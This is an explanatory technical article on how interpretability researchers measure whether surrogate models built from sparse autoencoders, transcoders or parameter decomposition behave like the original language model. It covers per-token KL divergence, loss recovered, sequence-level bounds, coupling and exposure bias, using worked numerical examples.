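# Per-token fidelity and fidelity over generated text in language model surrogates

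## What a surrogate is and the two ways to test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal parts do and how they combine to produce its outputs. Language models are hard to study this way because their parts rarely correspond to single operations that a person could name. Researchers therefore often take the trained model they want to understand (the original), replace some of its parts with simpler or more interpretable ones, and study the result (the surrogate). Findings about the surrogate apply to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

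To check that, researchers usually measure per-token fidelity by comparing the two models' predictions one token at a time on existing text. But people mostly use language models to write new text, and a surrogate that predicts existing text well may still write something different, so fidelity over generated text is a separate property.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), called the prefix, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the prefix in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each position separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky,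 Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes each sublayer as adding its output to a running sum, a vector called the residual stream, which later sublayers read. After the last layer, the model turns this vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

To generate text, software repeatedly picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Under sampling, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. A temperature setting of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens more strongly, and 0 means greedy decoding. A rollout is text that a model generates by reading back its own earlier tokens.

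### What researchers replace

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces a vector of activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, with an approximate copy. The encoder maps an activation vector x to a much longer vector, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder maps that back to x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each nonzero entry adds a multiple of one learned direction to x̂, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Training penalises both the squared error between x and x̂ and the number of active entries, so some error always remains. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*.

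A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE, but it replaces a computation rather than a representation. It takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, and cross-layer transcoders, which model the MLPs of many layers jointly. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built a version that keeps the MLPs of a base model and learns only the difference that fine-tuning made to them.

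Parameter decomposition works on the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer model into 38,912 rank-one pieces, each the outer product of two vectors, plus a remainder. Together, the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. About 10,000 of the pieces ended up being used. The model becomes a surrogate when a mask scales down or removes the pieces that a helper network scores as unimportant for the current token, which leaves about 205 active pieces per position on average. Different masks can therefore produce different surrogates from the same decomposition.

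Researchers use a replacement part by splicing it into the original model's forward pass. For an SAE, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes interrupting the run after a chosen layer, passing that layer's output through the SAE, and resuming from the reconstruction. Every later layer then works from a slightly wrong vector. Those layers were trained on the original's activations, and they may shrink the error, pass it on or amplify it. If the surrogate has replacement parts in several layers, the later parts receive inputs that the earlier ones have distorted.

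Where the SAE is spliced in also matters. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream damaged predictions more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although all of them reconstructed their targets about equally well. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the only channel between earlier and later layers, whereas a single sublayer contributes a small part of it, so even a large error in that sublayer's output is small relative to the whole stream.

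### Measuring the difference at one position

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "fidelity". Reconstruction is how closely a replacement part's output matches that of the part it replaces, and replacement is how closely the whole surrogate matches the original model. Reconstruction scores can be misleadingly high. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. For this reason, most evaluations also test the surrogate's predictions.

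The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in a text. Its unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token probability 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it probability 0.5 would score 0.69. The loss increase is the surrogate's loss minus the original's. Lieberum and colleagues call it delta LM loss, and Delisle and Tan call it splice cost. McDougall and colleagues still used it as a primary metric, and they say the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

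Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with a validation loss of 2.71. Their surrogates scored between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on the mask. Because small loss increases can be hard to judge, they looked at how far into training the original model had first reached the same loss. A surrogate with a loss of 2.72 matched the original at 82% of its training compute, while one with a loss of 2.84 matched it at only 27%.

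Many papers report loss recovered instead, which rescales the loss increase. The rescaling uses a deliberately bad model as the zero point, one in which the activations at the splice are all set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula in this form:

loss recovered = 1 − (surrogate loss − original loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

A perfect replacement scores 1 (or 100%), and one that does no better than zeros scores 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score turns negative when the replacement does worse than zeros. The denominator is the loss added by zeroing, so a high percentage may mean only that the zeroed model was very bad. Suppose the original has a loss of 3.0 and the surrogate 3.3. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 12, loss recovered is about 97%. If the splice is instead at a single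 MLP that the model can nearly do without, and zeroing it gives a loss of 3.6, the same 0.3 increase scores 50%.

Loss increase has a deeper limitation, which loss recovered inherits. It measures how well each model predicts the text, and only indirectly how far apart the models are. A surrogate can even predict the text better than the original does. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports such a case and finds that the gain came mostly on tokens that the original had already ranked first. The surrogate gave those tokens higher probability, which improved its predictions but also made it differ from the model under study.

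Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions directly. Write P for the original's next-token distribution and Q for the surrogate's, given the same prefix. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It weights each token by how likely the original is to produce it, and it becomes infinite if the surrogate rules out a token that the original allows. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

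For a worked case, take the prefix "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in" and imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, with these made-up probabilities:

| Next token | P | Q | ln(P/Q) | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.0426 | 0.02043 |
| New | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.0426 | −0.01958 |
| Manhattan | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.00085 |

The per-token KL divergence here is only 0.00085 nats. The loss increase depends on the text. If the next word is "Queens", the surrogate's loss is 0.0426 higher than the original's. If it is "New", the surrogate's loss is 0.0426 lower, which makes the surrogate look like the better model. In text sampled from the original, "Queens" comes next 48% of the time and "New" 46%, so the average loss increase is 0.00085, which equals the KL divergence. On human-written text, the average loss increase and the KL divergence can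 differ.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines a normalised version of KL divergence, the KL score, as 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's divergence from the original model to the zeroed model's divergence from it. Like loss recovered, this score depends on how bad the zeroed model is, so the raw divergence in nats is easier to compare across splice sites.

### Fixed text and rollouts

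All of these measures need a prefix, and there are two places to get one.

Under teacher forcing, the prefix comes from a fixed text. The term originally described a way of training. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989 and defines it as predicting each token from the true preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have chosen. The same procedure works as a test. Suppose we give both models a passage that continues "in Queens, New York" and compare their distributions at each position. After "in", the surrogate gives "New" a slightly higher probability than "Queens", but this doesn't affect later positions because the next prefix contains "Queens" for both models. Both then give a comma high probability. If the passage is 20 tokens long and the models agree everywhere else, the average KL divergence is about 0.00004 nats and the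 average loss increase is about 0.002. By either measure, the surrogate is nearly perfect. The test also takes little compute, since one pass through each model scores every position at once.

In a rollout, each model's prefix includes the tokens it has already generated. Under greedy decoding, the original picks "Queens" and the surrogate picks "New", so their prefixes differ from then on. The surrogate continues with "York City", and its next sentence follows from that wording. The two texts no longer line up position by position, and the teacher-forced scores don't measure what the surrogate does after "New", because teacher forcing never put "New" in the prefix.

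The KL divergence and the loss increase alone are not enough to predict where such a switch will happen. Suppose that at another position the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the surrogate gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The divergence there is 0.12 nats, about 140 times the value in the table, yet both models pick the same token under greedy decoding. The Feynman sentence changed because the top two tokens were nearly tied. The near-tie matters less under sampling, where the original would write "Queens" in 48 of 100 rollouts and the surrogate in 46, a difference that few experiments would detect.

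The Feynman sentence comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The full answers included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the runs used the same model, with no surrogate, and the answers differed because rounding varied with how the server grouped its computations. Replacement parts normally change a model's scores far more than rounding does, so they should tip near-ties at least as easily, though the experiment did not measure how often.

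Both versions of the birthplace are true, and a reader might not care which one appears, but other switches matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers. This evidence, too, concerns a single model under numerical noise.

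Conversely, a surrogate can disagree with the original on many tokens and still behave similarly overall. Hu and colleagues tested their surrogates on 5 million tokens that the original had generated. The best surrogate disagreed with the original about the most likely next token at 9.2% of positions, which would mean about 370 disagreements in a 4,000-token answer. Yet when the surrogates wrote their own answers to mathematics and science problems, the answers stayed coherent and about as long as the original's, from roughly 4,000 tokens on one benchmark to 13,000 on another. The surrogates typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. They kept the original's attention layers and a related model's MLPs, so they had less to approximate than a surrogate that replaces the MLPs with transcoders.

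An evaluation that uses rollouts does not always test text that the surrogate generated. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 rollouts from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and measured how much the loss on that text increased when they spliced in SAEs. This was teacher forcing, because the original model generated the text and the spliced model only scored it. In a rollout test of a surrogate, the surrogate must generate the text, with the replacement parts active at every step. Bushnaq and colleagues did generate text with their surrogates and judged it similar to the original model's in most cases, but only by reading samples side by side. They computed all their loss and KL divergence figures on fixed text.

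A good score under teacher forcing does not guarantee that a surrogate's rollouts will resemble the original's. The two are closely connected in principle, because the chain rule gives the probability of a whole text as the product of its next-token probabilities. But how closely the rollouts match depends on the next-token probabilities after every prefix the models might reach while generating, and a fixed text contains only some of those prefixes.

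## How per-token divergence adds up over a sequence

Because next-token probabilities multiply along a text, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts equals the sum of their expected per-token divergences, provided the prefixes are sampled from the model in the first argument of the KL divergence. Per-token divergence measured on that model's text therefore bounds how much the surrogate's rollouts can differ from the original's, but the bound soon becomes too loose to use as texts get longer.

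### The chain rule for KL divergence

Fix a prompt, and let x = (x₁, …, x_T) be a text of T tokens that follows it. Write x_<t for the tokens before position t. The original produces x with probability

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x_<T)

and the surrogate's probability Q(x) factors in the same way. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, derive the chain rule from this in a few steps:

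1. Take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). The products become a sum with one term per position, ln( P(x_t | x_<t) / Q(x_t | x_<t) ).
2. Average both sides over texts sampled from the original. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) over whole texts, by definition. The right side becomes a sum of averages.
3. Ignore the later tokens. The term for position t depends only on the first t tokens, and the probabilities of everything that could follow them add up to 1. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) spells this step out.
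4. In each term, hold the prefix fixed and average over x_t. The result is the per-token KL divergence after that prefix.

What remains is an average over prefixes that the original wrote:

KL(P‖Q) over texts = Σ_t E_{x_<t ~ P} [ KL( P(· | x_<t) ‖ Q(· | x_<t) ) ]

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) derives the same kind of sum by repeatedly applying a textbook rule for two variables. The derivation does not assume that tokens are independent or that the models are similar. No term is negative, so the total never shrinks as texts get longer. If the expected divergence is at least ε at every position, the total over T tokens is at least εT.

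KL(P‖Q) over a sequence has no extra term for mistakes that feed into later prefixes. If the surrogate gives too much probability to a wrong token, it must give less to the tokens the original would have written there, and the per-token divergence at that position already includes this. So when the prefixes are the original's own samples, the total grows with length, but the sum of the per-token divergences does not understate it. By contrast, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the squared Hellinger distance has only an approximate chain rule.

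Real texts vary in length. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) handles this by treating the end-of-text marker as one more token in the vocabulary, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) writes the result as the expected sum of per-token divergences over a text of random length. The divergences should therefore be summed within each text before averaging across texts. If one text has 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.03, their totals are 1 and 30 nats, which average 15.5. Averaging the two rates first and multiplying by the mean length of 550 gives only 11, because the longer text has the higher rate.

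The chain rule also applies only to the distributions that the models sample from. If the models generate at temperature 0.5, the per-token divergences must be computed from the probabilities at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding, each model produces only one text per prompt, so the sequence-level KL divergence is zero if the two texts match and infinite if they don't. Either can happen when the divergence at temperature 1 is small.

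Yao and colleagues measured this accumulation outside interpretability research, comparing a model using its full KV cache with the same model using a compressed one. The KV cache stores vectors for earlier tokens so that attention can read them again while a transformer generates text. With fourfold compression by a method called KVzip, at temperature 0.5, the divergence was about 0.023 nats per token and added up roughly linearly to about 6 nats after 250 tokens.

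They describe e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400, as the probability that the compressed model emits the full model's output, but it is a ratio of two probabilities. The compressed model typically assigns a text written by the full model about 1/400 of the probability that the full model assigns it, and both probabilities are minute for a text of 250 tokens. The addition of per-token divergences is a theorem, so it carries over to interpretable surrogates, but the rate of 0.023 does not. The total grows linearly with length only if the expected divergence is about the same at every position.

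### Whose text supplies the prefixes

Exchanging P and Q in the derivation gives the reverse divergence:

KL(Q‖P) over texts = Σ_t E_{x_<t ~ Q} [ KL( Q(· | x_<t) ‖ P(· | x_<t) ) ]

Swapping the two models in the KL divergence changes the formula at each position and also the source of the prefixes, which must now come from the surrogate's own rollouts. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, make this point about distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Forward KL over sequences requires text from the teacher, while reverse KL requires text from the student. A per-token divergence can be averaged over text from any source, but the average, though still meaningful, generally isn't the divergence between the two models' distributions over texts.

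Forward and reverse KL also respond to different faults. Forward KL is large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to something the original often writes, and reverse KL is large when the surrogate often writes something the original almost never would. Suppose that, after any prefix, the surrogate writes a stray character with probability 0.01, while the original does so with probability one in a million. The surrogate's other probabilities are all slightly lower to compensate. The forward divergence is then 0.010 nats per token and the reverse divergence is 0.082, about eight times as much. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are close at every token.

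A made-up example shows how much the choice of prefix can matter, even in texts of two tokens. The original begins its answer with "So" 99% of the time and "Wait" 1%, while the surrogate begins with "So" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10%. After "So", the two models agree exactly. After "Wait", the original continues with "let" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and the surrogate has these probabilities reversed, so the divergence there is 1.758 nats in either direction.

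| Direction and text | First token | Second token | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, original's text | 0.071 | 0.01 × 1.758 = 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Reverse, surrogate's text | 0.144 | 0.10 × 1.758 = 0.176 | 0.320 |
| Forward, corpus without "Wait" | 0.071 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Forward, corpus with "Wait" in half the texts | 0.071 | 0.50 × 1.758 = 0.879 | 0.950 |

The first two rows are the true sequence-level divergences, which readers can confirm by listing the possible texts and applying the definition directly. The corpus figures can be too low or too high, depending on how often the corpus contains the prefix on which the models disagree.

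The loss increase on a corpus is a different quantity again. Write D for the distribution that the corpus comes from. As Xu and colleagues explain, minimising next-token loss on samples from D amounts to minimising KL(D‖model) over whole sequences. The loss increase, summed over a text and averaged over the corpus, is therefore

KL(D‖Q) − KL(D‖P)

This is why it can be zero or negative for a surrogate that differs from the original, and why it equals KL(P‖Q) when the original generated the text.

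### From nats to a difference in behaviour

A total of 1 nat or 10 nats is hard to interpret by itself. Total variation helps relate it to what the models do. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event, such as "the answer is correct" or "the text contains a refusal". It equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes. In the Feynman sentence, the original gives "Queens" a probability of 0.48 and the surrogate gives it 0.46, and the total variation at that position is 0.02.

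Total variation also limits the gap in any behaviour score between 0 and 1, even a graded one. Let f(x) be the score of text x. The difference between the models' average scores is

Σ f(x) · (P(x) − Q(x))

For a score f between 0 and 1, the total variation is the largest possible difference between the original's average score and the surrogate's. The difference is largest when f is 1 on every text that the original is more likely to produce and 0 on every text that the surrogate is more likely to produce. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) uses the same identity for bounded functions. If the total variation over whole texts is 0.1 and the original answers 80% of questions correctly, the surrogate must answer between 70% and 90% correctly. The limit grows in proportion to the score's range, so with answers of up to 4,000 tokens, a total variation of 0.1 still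 allows a difference of 400 tokens in average length.

Total variation has no chain rule like the one for KL divergence, so the usual route is to add up the KL divergence over the text and convert the total. Pinsker's inequality does the conversion:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

The proof of the inequality starts with the case of two outcomes, where the original gives one of them probability p and the surrogate gives it q. Their KL divergence equals the integral of (p − x) / (x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the divergence is at least 2(p − q)², and |p − q| is the total variation. Distributions over many texts reduce to this case if we take the event on which the models differ most and record only whether it happened. This keeps the total variation the same, and discarding information can't increase KL divergence, so the inequality still holds.

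The bound is close to exact when the models are similar. The Feynman position has a KL divergence of 0.00085 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality gives 0.0206, and the true value is 0.02. Above 2 nats it is useless, because the limit exceeds 1 and total variation can never do so anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 1 however large the divergence gets:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

One of Canonne's proofs of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound uses the smaller and the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for each text x. The smaller values sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. The product of these sums is 1 − TV², which is at least e^(−KL) by the Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond that. Neither is the best possible bound at every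 divergence. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, computes the best possible bound numerically and finds that Pinsker's bound approaches it as the divergence goes to zero.

Suppose a surrogate has an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token on the original's own samples. We can compare the bounds with a true value in a simple case where, at every position, both models choose between two words that suit the sentence equally well. The original picks each word half the time, and the surrogate picks one of them 57% of the time, which makes the divergence 0.01 nats.

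| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | True value for the two-word surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 | 0.97 |

At 100 tokens, the guarantee is that no behaviour score differs by more than 0.71, which is of little use to an experimenter. At 1,000 tokens there is effectively no guarantee. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 through Pinsker's inequality, the total divergence over the text must be at most 0.02 nats, which averages 0.0002 nats per token for 100 tokens and 0.00002 for 1,000. The compressed cache that Yao and colleagues tested had a per-token divergence more than 1,000 times the 1,000-token limit.

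These are upper limits, and exceeding them does not show that a surrogate behaves differently. The two-word surrogate has a total variation of 0.97 at 1,000 tokens because someone who counted the two words could nearly always tell which model wrote a text. If the words are "but" and "however", the two models might solve the same problems.

Both inequalities hold for the forward and the reverse divergence, because total variation is symmetric. In the "So" and "Wait" example, the total variation is 0.09. The forward divergence of 0.089 nats bounds it at 0.21, and the reverse divergence of 0.320 nats bounds it at 0.40. A test on the original's samples can therefore bound how much the surrogate's rollouts differ from the original's without generating them, as long as the total divergence over the sequence stays small.

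### Making two models write the same text

Total variation also determines how often the two models could produce the same output. If they sample independently, their draws often differ even when their probabilities are close. At the Feynman position, independent draws match only about 45% of the time. A coupling draws from both models together while each still follows its own distribution, and a maximal coupling makes the draws match as often as possible. Levin states in course slides that the smallest achievable probability of a mismatch equals the total variation. At the Feynman position, draws from a maximal coupling match 98% of the time.

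Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up text generation, contains a maximal coupling for single tokens. A small model drafts a token, and a large model accepts or replaces it. Here the surrogate is the drafter and the original is the checker. The original accepts a drafted token with probability P/Q, or always if P is at least as large as Q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the surrogate gives too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall P − Q. In the Feynman sentence, the surrogate drafts "New" 48% of the time, and the rule replaces one in 24 of those drafts with "Queens", which restores the original's probabilities exactly.

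In speculative decoding, one model drafts tokens and another accepts or replaces each one. Suppose the surrogate drafts and the original checks. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, prove that the expected number of replacements in a text is then the sum of the expected total variations between the two models at each token, over prefixes written by the original. They also prove that no other accept-or-replace rule can reproduce the original's distribution with fewer expected replacements. A total variation of 0.01 at every step therefore means about 10 replacements per 1,000 tokens to turn the surrogate's writing into the original's.

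Under the token-by-token coupling, the models produce the same text only if they agree at every token. If the total variation between their next-token distributions is 0.01 after every prefix, they agree on all T tokens with probability 0.99^T, which is about 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.007 at 500. The first disagreement comes after about 100 tokens on average.

This 0.01 is a total variation, unlike the 0.01 in the earlier table, which was a KL divergence. Surrogates with the same KL divergence of 0.01 nats can have different total variations at each step, such as 0.07 for the two-word surrogate and 0.01 for the one that writes stray characters.

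Coupling whole texts at once can do much better than 0.99^T. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives two cases with independent steps that show how much. Both have a total variation of 0.01 at each of 100 steps:

- One model never produces a certain outcome, and the other produces it 1% of the time. The total variation over all 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, so no coupling can beat 0.99^100. The stray-character surrogate is nearly this case.
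- One model picks between two outcomes with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, and the other has them reversed. Over 100 steps the total variation is at most 0.1, so a coupling exists in which the two whole sequences agree at least 90% of the time.

For the near-even choice, most sequences contain roughly equal numbers of the two outcomes, and the models give such sequences almost the same probability. The token-by-token coupling doesn't benefit from this similarity because it counts one early mismatch as a failure for the entire sequence. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) applies the idea in practice by coupling blocks of tokens jointly.

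Per-token total variations alone don't determine the total variation for a whole text. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states that even for independent steps, they don't determine its approximate value. Their sum is an upper limit, but the true value can be far lower.

A low probability of agreement means only that two models rarely produce exactly the same text. Their scores can still have the same distribution if the score depends only on the final answer, because such a score ignores most of the wording.

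Similar wording does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Yao and colleagues tested a coding model with a compressed cache on tasks that needed a valid code patch or an exact function call. A word-overlap score stayed above 75% of its uncompressed level, but the share of validly formatted patches fell to nearly zero and function-call accuracy fell below 10%. Although this result comes from cache compression, the same scoring problem arises for any surrogate that writes code, because one wrong token can break a program.

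### Why a small average can mislead

A small average per-token divergence can hide a large difference for three separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Even a small per-token divergence adds up over a long answer. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 4,000 tokens accumulates 40 nats, even if the researcher measured the per-token divergence correctly on the original model's own samples. Researchers can estimate this total by multiplying the average per-token divergence by the typical length of a rollout. They can't tell from the total how much of it affects behaviour, since all 40 nats might come from harmless word choices.

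The prefixes may also be wrong, and multiplying by length doesn't correct for that. In the "So" and "Wait" example, a corpus without "Wait" gives a divergence of 0.071 nats, while the reverse divergence on the surrogate's own text is 0.320 nats. More text from the same corpus would make the 0.071 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.320. Taking the prefixes from the model whose text the question is about fixes this problem.

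Very different surrogates can also have the same average divergence. Suppose a surrogate matches its original exactly on 99 prompts out of 100 but differs by 1 nat per token on the last, which is in French. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.01 nats per token and 10 nats per answer, the same as for the two-word surrogate. But this surrogate may be useless in French and perfect otherwise, while the two-word surrogate differs a little everywhere.

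Pinsker's inequality gives no information when applied to the average of 10 nats, but it does when applied to each prompt separately. It shows that the total variation is 0 for the 99 prompts, and gives no useful limit for the French one, where the total variation can be at most 1 anyway. The average gap in any behaviour score over all 100 prompts is therefore at most 0.01, although the gap on the French prompt could be as large as 1. A researcher who keeps only the overall mean cannot recover either of these facts.

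## Whether errors compound when the surrogate reads its own output

In a rollout, the surrogate builds some prefixes that the original would rarely write. If the surrogate imitates the original less well after such prefixes, one error makes further errors more likely, and a test on fixed text underestimates how much the two models' outputs differ. Researchers call this mismatch between the prefixes a model is trained on and those it builds while generating exposure bias, and they have disagreed since the 2010s about how much harm it does. The main measurements come from ordinary and distilled language models, so they apply to interpretable surrogates only by analogy.

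### Accumulation and compounding

Suppose a surrogate diverges from its original by 0.01 nats per token after every prefix. Its errors accumulate steadily, reaching 10 nats over 1,000 tokens whichever model wrote the prefixes. Errors compound if the surrogate instead diverges by 0.01 nats per token after ordinary prefixes but by 0.5 nats once its own text contains a mistake. Its divergence on the original's text is still about 0.01 nats per token, but in its own rollouts the average divergence per token rises as the text grows, because the text is more likely to contain a mistake already.

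To tell accumulation from compounding, researchers can compute the average divergence at position t on two sets of prefixes, one written by the original and one by the surrogate:

D_P(t) = E_{x_<t ~ P} [ KL( P(· | x_<t) ‖ Q(· | x_<t) ) ]

D_Q(t) = E_{x_<t ~ Q} [ KL( P(· | x_<t) ‖ Q(· | x_<t) ) ]

D_P and D_Q differ only in the source of the prefixes. If they are equal, errors accumulate steadily. If D_Q is higher by a constant factor, the surrogate does worse on its own text, but the total error still grows in proportion to length. Errors compound in the strict sense when the ratio of D_Q to D_P keeps rising with t. The two should be compared position by position, because some positions, such as the start of an answer, may be harder to match regardless of where the prefix came from.

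The sum of D_P over a text is the forward KL divergence between the models' distributions over texts, by the chain rule. The sum of D_Q is neither the forward nor the reverse divergence, because it applies the forward formula to prefixes generated by the surrogate. Papers on exposure bias call this second sum the regret.

In the "So" and "Wait" example, D_P at the second token is 0.018 nats and D_Q is 0.176, ten times as much, because the surrogate writes "Wait" ten times as often as the original. More generally, if the surrogate reaches no prefix more than C times as often as the original does, D_Q is at most C times D_P, so a small C rules out severe compounding. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to prove a bound on exposure bias. For long texts, C can be very large. The two-word surrogate can produce a run of 100 of its favoured words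 about 490,000 times as often as the original. Its errors still don't compound at all, because its divergence is the same after every prefix, so a large C is weak evidence of compounding.

### Why errors could grow with the square of length

The classic argument comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's decisions, for example how to steer a car. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the learner's decisions change the situations it meets later, and they derive a bound on its extra cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. The reasoning goes as follows:

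1. In situations that the expert reaches, the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at any given step is therefore at most ε, and the probability of any mistake in T steps is at most Tε.
3. After the first mistake, assume the worst, which is that every remaining step goes wrong. There are at most T of them, and each costs at most 1.
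4. The expected cost is then at most Tε · T, or T²ε.

For sampled text, "mistake" can mean a mismatch under the token-by-token coupling, and ε is then the expected total variation between the next-token distributions.

The square comes entirely from the third step, which assumes that the learner never recovers. The table shows the expected number of bad tokens for a made-up surrogate that makes a mistake with probability 0.0001 per token.

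| Tokens | Each mistake spoils one token | Each mistake spoils about 20 tokens | The surrogate never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 4 | 187 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 8 | 703 |

If the surrogate recovers from its errors, doubling the length of the text doubles the amount of bad text, even if each recovery takes 20 tokens. If it doesn't recover, doubling the length almost quadruples the amount of bad text, until most of the text is bad and the growth slows.

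The quadratic bound applies to a cost that adds up token by token. It is looser than necessary for total variation between whole texts, although *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) states the quadratic rate for that quantity in distilled models. Two coupled texts can differ only if a mismatch occurred, and the probability of that is at most Tε. With ε at 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, at most 10% of texts contain a mismatch. Compounding can make those texts worse, but it can't raise their share above 10%. If each whole answer is scored between 0 and 1, the average score can therefore shift by at most 0.1. The limit stops being useful once Tε reaches 1, which takes only 100 tokens at a total variation of 0.01 per token. Beyond that length, whether the surrogate recovers from a mismatch matters a great deal.

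### Early tests on language models

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, carried the argument over to language models and defined two measures. Write R(l) for the sum of D_Q over the first l tokens and ε(l) for the average of D_P over the same tokens. Then

accumulated error = R(l) / ε(l)

excess error = ( R(l) − l·ε(l) ) / ( l·ε(l) ) × 100%

If error accumulates steadily, the accumulated error equals l and the excess error is 0%. An excess of 50% means the total error on the model's own text is one and a half times the total predicted from the fixed-text figure.

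They tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each and let it generate up to 512 tokens. The target should have been the distribution of human-written text, but nobody can compute that, so they used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in. A surrogate test needs no stand-in, because the target is the original model, which can compute next-token probabilities after any prefix.

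In Arora and colleagues' measurements, accumulated error exceeded what steady accumulation would produce by 39% for sampling at temperature 1, 61% for greedy decoding and 70% for beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable. They describe this growth as near-quadratic, but the worst case for 512 tokens would be 512 times the steady total. The decoding method may explain part of the excess. About 90% of the four-token sequences in greedy text were repeats, against 19% in sampled text. Some of the measured divergence may therefore come from how the two models handle repetition, and a surrogate that samples its text would repeat itself less often.

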